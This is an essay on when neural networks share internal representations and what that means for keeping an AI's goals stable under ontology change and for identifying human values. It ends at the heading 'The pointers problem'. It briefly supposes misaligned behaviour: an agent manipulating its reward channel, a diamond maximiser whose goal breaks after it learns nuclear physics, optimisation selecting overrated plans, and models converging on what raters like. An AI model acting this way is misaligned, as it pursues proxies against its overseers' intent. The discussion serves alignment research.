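Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can fit its training data as well as possible. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible Q, and the readout by Q⁻¹, gives another solution. If the hidden layer has more units than the task needs, the extra units can also, for example, respond to irrelevant parts of the input, provided that the readout cancels their effect. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing any output.

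A representation is called task-specific if the training data alone determine how similar each pair of inputs is inside the network. It is called task-agnostic if the similarities also depend on which of the possible weights the network has. If networks trained on the same data have task-specific representations of the same type, those representations match up to rotation and reflection.

Low generalisation error, meaning few mistakes on new data, does not imply that two networks work the same way internally. The two copying networks give the same output for every input, so they score the same on any test set. Robustness to input noise does not imply it either. If noise changes (3, 5) to (3.01, 5), both networks return (3.01, 5).

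Noise in the weights does distinguish the two networks. If the bottom-right weight of the first layer rises by 0.01, it goes from 1 to 1.01 in the first network, and the input (0, 1) produces (0, 1.01). In the second network it goes from 0.1 to 0.11, so the same input produces the hidden state (0.9, 0.11) and the output (−0.09, 1.1). The second network's first layer maps the two inputs close together, so its readout needs large weights to separate them. Those weights multiply an error in the second hidden unit by −9 in one output and by 10 in the other.

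Braun and colleagues proved that, with suitably scaled random noise in the weights, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where W₁ is the first layer, W₂ is the readout, X contains the training inputs and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is 2 + 2 = 4 for the first copying network and 1.82 + 182 = 183.82 for the second. If every weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical error in the output is about 0.02 for the first network and 0.14 for the second.

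Four is the lowest value any network can reach on this task, and only networks whose first layer rotates or reflects the input reach it. These networks all keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) at right angles. In general, the solutions most robust to weight noise have task-specific representations, so two such networks must agree.

The result holds exactly only for two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in nonlinear ones. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then rescaled units, added idle units or duplicated existing ones in ways that left every output unchanged. Adding noise to the weights raised the test error faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Duplication increased this sensitivity less than the other changes did, because noise in two copies of a unit partly averages out.

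Braun and colleagues suggest that training may find the robust solutions, because many training methods favour small weights, but the analysis does not show this. If training does find them, separately trained networks may share a representation as much because of this preference as because of the task, and networks trained with other preferences could differ. Even a preference for small weights does not single out one pattern of similarities, because the solutions with the smallest weights and those most robust to weight noise have different patterns unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

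### What a readout could extract

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proved that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The copying networks do not contradict this result, because the paper defines both terms differently.

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two networks' representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct answer to some task. The representations are functionally similar for that task if

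I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B to someone who already knows C. The condition requires that neither representation adds information about the answer Y beyond what the other gives. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input X in place of Y. If neither representation adds information about the input, neither can add information about an answer that depends only on the input, so representational similarity implies the first kind of similarity.

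On this definition, functional similarity depends on what the best possible readout could extract, regardless of the network's own readout. The copying network and the version with swapped rows are functionally similar in this sense, because a suitable readout could recover (3, 5) from the hidden values 7.5 and 0.5 in either. Braun and colleagues instead compare the networks' actual outputs, which differ.

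The two papers also compare representations differently. Almudévar and Ortega define similarity relative to a chosen family of readouts, such as all linear maps or only rotations. The original two copying networks have similar representations if we allow all linear maps, because Q turns one hidden state into the other, but not if we allow only rotations.

Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity under these definitions either. Two networks might both identify handwritten digits perfectly while one also keeps information about the slant of the writing and the other about the thickness of the pen. Almudévar and Ortega also proved that similarity on a fine-grained task guarantees similarity on any coarser task derived from it, but not the reverse. Two representations that carry the same information about dog breeds must carry the same information about whether an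 animal is a dog, but two that match on whether an animal is a dog may carry different information about its breed.

They made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers. They measured functional similarity by stitching pairs of networks together, and counted it as high if the stitched network kept over 95% of the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability of high functional similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also had high functional similarity.

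The theorem applies to perfect similarity, and a high score is not always enough. Suppose we set the second hidden unit of the second copying network to zero. Over the four inputs used for CKA above, that unit accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the hidden layer, so the old and new representations each explain more than 99% of the variation in the other. But the inputs (0, 1) and (0.9, 0) now produce the same hidden state, so no readout can distinguish them.

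### When equal outputs fix the representation

For one large class of models, which includes most language models, equal outputs do imply closely related representations in the last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that assign probabilities by the rule

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the last hidden state for a text x and g(y) is a learned vector for each possible next token y. They proved that if two models of this kind give the same probability to every token after every text, then f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A, provided that the tokens' vectors are varied enough.

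The proof compares ratios of probabilities. Take a model whose last hidden state is a single number and which has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The logarithm of p(yes)/p(no) is then f(x) × (g(yes) − g(no)). Suppose the difference g(yes) − g(no) is 2 in one model and 4 in another. If both models give a log ratio of 6 after some text, their hidden states must be 3 and 1.5. If they match on every text, the second model's hidden state must always be half the first's. When the hidden state has M numbers, M independent pairs of tokens give M such equations, which together determine A. This needs at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers in its last hidden state.

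A can be any invertible matrix, including Q. The theorem therefore rules out a nonlinear relation between two models' representations, but allows their angles and distances to differ as much as those of the copying networks. It also covers only the last hidden layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much stronger linear relations between the last layers than between earlier ones. This is what one would expect from the theorem, but the four models do not give identical probabilities, so strictly it does not apply to them.

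Nearly identical probabilities are not enough, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed. Suppose two models label the same picture, with these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Second model | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.002 here. Yet "dog" is nine times as likely as "bus" in the first model and one ninth as likely in the second. The theorem relies on these ratios, while the KL divergence gives little weight to labels that are very unlikely in both models.

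Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations. In one simulated series of model pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear correlation between the representations, whose maximum is 1, never rose above 0.001.

Similar performance does not ensure similar representations. Two training runs of an image classifier with a two-dimensional last hidden layer reached nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear correlation between their representations was 0.55. In one run, the pictures of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. The two classifiers did not assign nearly identical probabilities, however, because the KL divergence between them was above 1.1.

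Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure, on which close agreement does guarantee similar representations. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely labels count too. If two models differ by at most ε on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε on a scale where 1 means no linear relation. This limit is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0007 for the smallest GPT-2. Their image classifiers differed too much for the limit to be informative. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had closer probabilities and more similar representations, which suggests that size may make representations more similar even where the proof guarantees nothing.

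For earlier layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved a result with a different condition. Suppose that every successful training run gives a network with the same outputs, and that the layers after the one of interest change distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the representations in that layer agree across runs, up to rotation, reflection and shifting, with an error of at most

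c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on L. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error. The second copying network is far from this case. Its hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.14 apart and its outputs are 1.41 apart, so the readout stretches that distance tenfold. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test in real networks, although several common training techniques push networks towards it.

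These theorems relate one model's representation to another's. Nelson and colleagues distinguish such agreement between runs from agreement with the hidden factors that produced the data. The second kind needs further assumptions about how the data arose. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) likewise observes that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues connects two learned representations to each other but not to the true factors.

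### One picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw skulls that look identical. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output at every pixel. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers converted it into a standard layered form, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce its picture.

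The networks differ greatly inside. The evolved network has left–right symmetry from its early layers onward, and it has separate units for features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry does not appear until the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull wink or change the height of its mouth, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as fractured, because it handles the two sides of the face separately, and entangled, because those parts interfere with one another. They call this a difference in representation, but whether a network computes a feature once and reuses it is also part of its algorithm.

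One possible objection is that the trained network may contain the same orderly features in a rotated form, spread over many units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues looked at other combinations of units and also changed the weights in random directions. The evolved network's skull image still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's did not. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it relies on judging a few pictures by eye. It also doesn't establish what caused the difference, because the evolved network grew gradually from smaller ones and had people guiding it.

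Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence is much weaker. They report that GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned one general procedure or may have separate procedures that now cover more cases, and that one cannot tell which from correct answers alone.

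In the skull example, the picture already shows every output, so further testing of outputs could not reveal the difference between the networks. The difference matters only if someone changes the networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention.

### Agreement as a requirement and as evidence

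An argument may depend on internal agreement between two systems, or it may use that agreement only as evidence that they will behave alike on new inputs. To find out which, suppose the two systems will give the same output for every input they ever receive but work differently inside. If the conclusion still follows, the argument depends only on their behaviour.

A hospital replacing one network for diagnosing eye disease with another wants the same diagnoses as before, including for images from a camera it has not bought yet. If someone could guarantee this, the hospital would have no reason to care whether the networks share features. But nobody can test the networks on future images, so shared features are useful as evidence that the diagnoses will match.

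An engineer who wants to use a decoder built for one network's hidden layer on another network needs the two to agree in representation, not just in output. A decoder that reads the second input number from the second hidden unit gets 5 from the first copying network and 0.5 from the second, although their outputs agree. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, a decoder trained on a network's starting representation soon stopped working as the weights changed, even though the outputs stayed identical. Similarly, an artist who wants to make the skull wink by adjusting a weight needs a network with a particular internal organisation, not just one that produces the same picture.

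If an argument requires agreement and the agreement is missing, the argument fails. More tests of behaviour will not repair it unless something connects behaviour to representation, as the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does for identical probabilities. If agreement is only evidence, its absence removes one reason for the conclusion, but other evidence can replace it. The hospital could borrow the new camera and test both networks on a few hundred images.

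Some similarities between systems are better evidence than others that their outputs will match on new inputs. A shared representation supports that prediction only if the systems' later layers also use it in the same way and the representations still match on the new inputs. Two features that respond to the same mushrooms in every training photograph may still respond differently to an unfamiliar species. A shared algorithm is better evidence, because it implies the same outputs wherever both systems follow it. Researchers can check whether both systems follow it only on the inputs they have, but knowing the algorithm helps them choose which of those to check. For example, if they know that a network adds numbers by averaging points on a circle, they will test pairs of numbers that lie on opposite sides.

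A mismatch between representations is harder to interpret than a match. One of the copying networks places two inputs 90° apart and the other places the same inputs 6° apart, yet their outputs are always the same. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks' outputs will differ, unless there is reason to think that the layers after the point of comparison do not make up for the difference.

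## What an argument for stable learned ontologies needs

A machine's goal, like a decoder, can depend on the machine's internal states. If further training changes how the machine represents the world, the part that evaluates outcomes may no longer work. Peter de Blanc analyses this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) for a machine with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state in the machine's ontology.

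Programmers can write such a rule by hand if they understand the ontology, which is likely if they designed it and less likely if the machine learned it. De Blanc therefore considers a machine that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later adopts a better one. Its utility function assigns no numbers to the new ontology's states. In one of his examples, a machine that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious how the machine should evaluate anything.

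The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the machine's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc objects that programmers care about what happens in the world, and reward is only a proxy for that, which the machine may try to manipulate.

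### Mapping a new model onto an old one

De Blanc's solution keeps the old utility function and translates the new model's states into the old model's. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average value of those old states, weighted by probability.

He works this out for models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A second map, ψ, translates old states into new ones. The maps are good if each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the best maps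 minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the total KL divergence between the matrices' columns.

De Blanc tested this on a machine that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was:

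| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 3 | 4 |

The translated goal gives square 5 a value of 1 and every other square 0, so the machine still goes to the right end. This goal was easy to translate because the machine can detect when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand in the second of the original four squares, the same map would have given the new square 2 a value of 1 and the new square 3 a value of about 0.5, although nobody had decided that the middle of the corridor was half as good.

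The two corridor models agree almost completely about what the sensors will show and how one state follows another. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, different time steps and models with continuous states.

### A goal about diamonds

Alignment researchers often discuss a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. The machine's model lists atoms by type, with carbon as type 6, and its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

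When experiments reveal nuclei, the machine's behavior depends on which hypotheses it can represent. If it can represent only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of the new data might be that a giant computer built from such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the machine the results. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world that contains the computer, and its behavior in our world would be hard to predict.

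If the machine adopts nuclear physics, its new model contains no type-6 atoms. The sensible response is to count nuclei with six protons instead, but nobody has a general rule that produces this response. The new model also distinguishes isotopes, which the old one could not. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as carbon-12, the most common isotope, but it has two more neutrons. Whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond depends on what people wanted the diamond for.

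A change like this could happen without new physics. A practical machine would represent an aeroplane using coarser objects, such as wings, rather than tracking every atom. It might reorganise those objects whenever it found a more efficient way to store them.

### The argument in five steps

Many people expect learned ontologies to be more stable than these examples suggest, because separately trained models already have a lot in common. Their argument has five steps, each with different requirements.

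| Step | Claim | Agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goal refers to a concept in its present world model | None between systems, but the machine must use the concept when it chooses |
| 2 | Separately trained models share that concept today | In concepts, between different models, over today's situations |
| 3 | What makes them share it will persist | None directly, since this is a claim about the cause of the agreement |
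| 4 | So the machine's later models will contain a translation of the concept | In concepts, between earlier and later versions of one machine, over every situation the later version meets or creates |
| 5 | The goal will follow the translation | In causal use, between the same two versions |

The claim that a goal refers to a concept is an assumption about how learned systems are organised. *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment*, a post on an alignment research forum, criticises researchers for trying to extract ontologies from neural networks without a compelling case for expecting networks to have them. Programmers gave the corridor machine a list of states, but a trained network has only weights and activations.

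Researchers have shown that some features, such as the direction for grammatical number that Schiffman found in six language models, affect what networks do. A goal about diamonds would need a feature that covers diamonds in general and influences the machine's choices. A network might instead have separate features for diamonds in jewellery, in drill bits and in chemistry textbooks, much as Kumar and colleagues' trained network handled the two sides of a skull separately. A goal attached to one of these features would not be about diamonds in general, even before the ontology changed.

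The evidence that different models share concepts today is mixed. Vision and language models agree more often than chance on which inputs are neighbours, and pairs of related language models have some matching features. These results concern averages or selected features, but the argument needs evidence about the particular concept that defines the goal. The conclusion does not require other models to share that concept, because if one machine kept its concept of diamond through every change, its goal would be safe in this respect even if no other machine had the concept. Agreement between models matters here only as evidence that something other than chance produces the concept and will produce it again.

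### One machine over time

Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models at one time, but the argument is about one machine before and after it learns something. Systems can agree with one another at every stage while all of them change. For example, chemists who thought heat was a fluid shared the concept of caloric, but later chemists abandoned it.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, followed world models through training. The models predict what a camera will show after a given action in five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and handling a rope. Each has a fixed image encoder and a predictor that learns how the scene changes. The predictors had the same design but received features from seven different encoders. Li and colleagues saved each predictor after 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 passes through the training data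 and measured how many nearest neighbours it shared with one fully trained predictor they chose as a reference.

With two of the encoders, SigLIP and MAE, the overlap with the reference rose clearly during training in most tasks. Both are transformers, like the reference's encoder. With ResNet, which has an older, convolutional design, the overlap stayed low. Poor performance does not explain this in the maze, where the ResNet model reached its target 76% of the time, slightly more often than three models whose encoders were larger versions of the reference's own. When training continued for up to 50 passes, the models stayed in roughly the same order, but their overlap did not rise steadily.

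Overlap was usually lower in the predictors' states after one pass than in the encoders' features, then often rose again by the tenth pass, so the predictors did not simply inherit this similarity from their encoders. Li and colleagues also joined layers from different predictors with small trained adapters, and several of the combined models could still plan well.

These results support the idea that learning to predict the same environment makes models more alike, within limits that the architecture sets. They are less informative about whether a concept survives, because they compare a predictor over time with a different model, the reference. A predictor can move closer to the reference while losing distinctions it made at the start. The environments also stayed the same, so nothing like the discovery of nuclei occurred.

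Schiffman's modular-addition networks kept adding frequencies, and in Braun and colleagues' simulations a decoder stopped working. Both studies follow one network over time and show that its internal encoding changed, but not that it lost a concept. A more direct test could train a crosscoder on several stages of one model and look for features that disappear, although this method may miss a feature that has taken a new form.

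A larger model can stand in for a later version of a smaller one, so studies of model size can offer evidence about whether learned ontologies stay stable as a system improves. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies in which more powerful models had more similar representations. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Whether the trend holds depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. If it does, it implies that representations change as systems improve, because if weak models differ from one another and strong models do not, most weak models must change a good deal to become strong. The trend is therefore more reassuring about goals that engineers define late, in a model already close to the common pattern, than about goals they define early.

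### Three explanations of convergence

Whether models will continue to share a concept depends on why they share it now. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed one explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions too, and the abstractions come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance.

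The third and most mathematical claim is that most details about a small region never affect anything far away, because noise destroys them as they spread. Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the game of passing on a whispered message, applies to worlds where things interact directly only with their neighbours. In such a world, information stays relevant over a long distance only if it passes almost perfectly from each step to the next. For example, someone across the room from a box of gas can predict a lot from its temperature and almost nothing from the position of one molecule. This is a fact about the gas, so it should still hold when a machine gets a better model of it.

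The theorem describes which information survives but doesn't cover what a learner does with it. When an interviewer asked which agents would converge, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address this. He added that a system can behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between. He expects training to favour natural abstractions because it favours solutions that still work after small changes to the parameters or the data. As evidence that people share abstractions, he observes that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, which would be impossible if it had to consider every way of sorting pictures into two groups. This is weaker evidence about machines, because babies also share a brain design.

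*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less ambitious explanation based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast and efficiently. Their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid face many of the same demands but have no backbone, and they look quite different. In the same way, learners may arrive at similar abstractions because they have similar data, similar tasks and limited resources. Limited memory is a very general pressure. An exact description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes, so any learner with limited memory benefits from treating the apple as one object. Other abstractions may depend on the learner's senses, size or architecture, and disappear when these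 change.

The post's main example of dependence on architecture is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution image classifier, whose errors looked more meaningful to people. The later attacks fooled this classifier on most pictures, so the example is weaker than the post suggests. Li and colleagues' ResNet result may be better support, since the predictor, environment and objective were the same and only the encoder differed.

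Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses compete. One replied that the important pressures are close to universal: learners need to predict well and to save time and memory. If convergence required learners to share more than these pressures, it would be a weaker and less interesting claim. Another reply, in a later copy of the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discussion, was that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

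This seems to explain why wings evolved more than once, but not whether a shared trait will last. Penguins descend from birds that flew, and the physics of flight has not changed since, yet their wings have become flippers. Similarly, a machine could stop using temperature, even if temperature remains an excellent summary of a gas, because the machine's task has changed or it can now run a more detailed model.

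Other replies to the post concerned what counts as a natural grouping. Colours that are close together in red, green and blue coordinates may be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. One reader argued that natural abstractions therefore require a naturally correct set of dimensions. Another answered that the research uses information theory to avoid choosing any dimensions, and that a pattern can be recoverable from data even when it forms no visible cluster. This approach avoids the choice by permitting every reversible transformation of the coordinates, so two systems can share an abstraction in this sense without agreeing on which things are similar.

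The third explanation is that models agree because people made their training data. People decide what to photograph and write about. Cameras record roughly the range of light that people can see, and microphones record the range of sound that they can hear. A vision model and a language model can both learn about cars because people take pictures of cars and talk about them. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but these too come from instruments that people built to measure what was important according to their theories. The concept of a chair might not help a model trained only on simulations of quantum systems.

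*Reality and Practice* accepts that representations have converged but argues that the data are enough to explain it. The mathematics behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis leads to statistics about which things occur together in the data, and the hypothesis adds the idea of a single underlying reality. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. An OpenAI researcher, quoted on Willison's blog (2024), gave an extreme version of the data explanation, having found that large enough models trained for long enough on the same dataset all end up at the same point, whatever their design. This is too strong as a general rule, because McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT had the same design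 and training data but still behaved differently on unusual sentences.

People's influence on the data does not show that they invented the patterns in it. Photographs of dogs contain the shape of dogs because dogs have that shape. All three causes may therefore contribute to the same concept, but each would stop supporting it under different conditions.

| Main cause of agreement | What could end it |
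|---|---|
| Structure in the world | The machine deals with situations or scales where the old summary no longer predicts well |
| Shared pressures on learners | A new architecture, a new task or much greater resources |
| Shared human data and instruments | The machine learns mainly from its own actions, experiments or sensors |

Existing evidence does not separate these causes well, because the models researchers compare usually share a world, many training pressures and human data. Reinforcement learning could weaken the influence of human data, because the system learns from the results of its own actions and so partly determines what it learns from. For most concepts, the claim that the cause will persist is therefore the least certain step in the argument. That claim is easier to defend for a concept like that of a solid object, which all three causes favour, than for one that mainly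 reflects what people write about.

### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a result that could replace part of this speculation with a checkable condition. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models explain the same observations using latents, which are variables the agents do not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

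Suppose a machine prints cards in pairs. Both cards in a pair have the same colour, red or blue, and the machine chooses a separate number from 1 to 9 for each. Alice explains the pairs by a latent with two values, red and blue. It meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, neither card tells us anything more about the other. Here, when we know the colour, the number on one card is no help in guessing the number on the other.
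- **Redundancy.** Each card alone is enough to determine the latent. We can see the colour on either.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, agree on how to divide them into two parts (here, the two cards), and use latents that mediate between those parts. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

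The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent must capture everything the cards share, since otherwise the cards would still be related once we knew it. Both cards show the colour, so his latent determines the colour. Conversely, Bob could use the whole first card or the whole second card as his latent, since either one mediates. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, each card must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. A latent that combined the colour with the first card's number would fail, because Bob could not work out that number from the second card.

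Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow approximate ones. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match. Knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias would then leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

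Some useful latents are not natural even approximately. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two tests with independent errors are each right 90% of the time. The disease mediates between the results, but one result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the disease. Bob could predict the results equally well with a model that omits the disease and makes the second result depend directly on the first. Grouping many observations can help. With 500 tests in each group, either group would almost settle whether the patient is ill, just as 500 rolls of a die give a good estimate of its bias.

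To apply the theorem to a change of ontology, let Alice be the old model and Bob the new one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with theories nobody has thought of yet. Temperature is their standard example. Separate portions of a gas at equilibrium give nearly the same estimate of its temperature, and once the temperature is known, their details are almost independent. A goal about temperature could therefore have survived the end of the caloric theory, at least for ordinary gases, although a goal about the amount of caloric might not have.

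The assumption of shared predictions limits this guarantee. A machine usually adopts a new model because that model predicts something better, and the theorem covers only those parts of the world where the old model was already right. For example, the old and new models of matter might agree about how a piece of ordinary carbon burns and what light it gives off when hot. If carbon is a natural latent over these two observations, the new model must determine whether a sample like this is carbon. The theorem does not cover experiments where the models disagree, which may be the ones that reveal isotopes.

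The approximate version is also weak because its errors are averages over the situations that both agents expect. If the new model leaves a two-way choice completely open in 1% of cases and settles it in all the others, the average uncertainty is only 0.01 bits. A machine that tries to maximise something may create such rare cases, for example by building materials that don't occur in nature. The theorem also assumes exact agreement on the probabilities of the observations. In a different setting, Nielsen and colleagues found that models that assign nearly equal probabilities can have very different representations, so an exact result may not extend to models that only roughly agree.

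Finally, the theorem allows the translation to be any function, however complicated. It guarantees that a new model of the right kind contains enough information to recover the concept, but not that the model has a separate feature for it or that engineers could find one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They expect systems that predict well through a narrow channel to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that carry everything two observations share. This expectation is plausible, but they did not prove it.

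### Concepts and the procedures that extend them

If the old and new models apply a concept to exactly the same things, including everything the machine will ever meet, how each model recognises those things makes no difference to the goal. For example, the machine will count the same crystals as diamond. On this view, agreement in concepts is enough for the translation, and agreement in procedure is at most evidence that the concepts agree.

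The opposing view is that the procedure matters because it fixes how a concept applies to new cases. Kelly makes a related claim in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, that an AI system's algorithm, in Marr's sense, determines what kind of system it is. Suppose one model identifies elements by how they bond and another by how much their atoms weigh. Nearly all carbon atoms in ordinary samples have about the same weight, so the models would agree on any test with those samples. The first model would also identify carbon-14 as carbon, but the second might call it nitrogen, since most nitrogen atoms also have a weight of about 14.

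This example doesn't refute the first view, because the two models never had the same concept of carbon. But it shows how knowing a model's procedure can help reveal a difference in concepts, since an engineer who knew that one model identified carbon by weight would know to test it on isotopes.

Two machines could agree on every case that an old concept covers and still disagree about a case it doesn't cover, because they revise their concepts differently. For example, the atomic model had no isotopes, so nothing in it determines whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. De Blanc's search found several locally best maps between the corridors, so even there the translation could depend on where the search began. An argument for stable goals therefore needs premises about the procedure that translates old terms into a new model, because that procedure determines the answer in cases like these.

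### Whether the goal follows the translation

A new model may contain a perfect translation of the old concept, but the goal may still not use it. The diamond machine's utility function counts type-6 atoms. The nuclear model may represent nuclei with six protons, and the bonds between them, in full detail. But if nobody changes the utility function, it counts no type-6 atoms and gives every plan a value of zero, including plans that would make diamonds.

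In a trained network, the world model and the part that evaluates outcomes may learn together. Further training could keep them connected, but only if the training signal continues and covers situations where the old and new concepts apply differently. If engineers trained the evaluating part once and then let only the world model improve, nothing would keep the two connected, and the evaluating part could fail as Braun and colleagues' decoder did.

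A capable machine might foresee the problem and translate its goal before it changes its model. But it would need a standard for a good translation, and its old utility function cannot supply one for states that the function does not cover. It could also ask its programmers what they meant by "diamond", but it would first have to find them in its new model. If the old model defined them as arrangements of indivisible atoms, the machine would have to translate "programmer" before it could do so.

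## What an argument for value identification needs

A stable goal is useful only if it was a good goal to begin with. The hope behind value identification is that a trained model already represents what people value, so that engineers only have to find this representation and connect it to the part of the system that chooses actions. The plan has four steps:

1. The model has a concept close enough to what people value. The model and people must agree in concepts, including on cases that nobody has judged yet.
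2. Engineers can locate the concept with the evidence they have. People's judgments of particular cases must fit the right concept better than they fit similar ones, such as the concept of what people approve of.
3. The concept stays correct when a system optimises for it strongly. The model and people must agree on the strange cases that a search for the highest score turns up, as well as on typical ones.
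4. The concept governs what the system does. The system must use the concept as its goal, which is a fact about its procedure.

None of these steps requires two models to agree. Such agreement is weak evidence even for the first step, because networks can share errors that people do not make, as they do with adversarial images. Training can also make models converge on the wrong concept. If every company rewards its models for answers that raters like, the models may converge on what raters like.

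The third step requires more than the first because optimisation tends to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose a model's concept of a good plan matches people's judgment except for one plan in 10,000, which the model scores above every good plan although people would hate it. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of choosing such a plan. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 100,000 is almost certain to choose one, even though the concept is equally accurate in both cases.

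### The pointers problem

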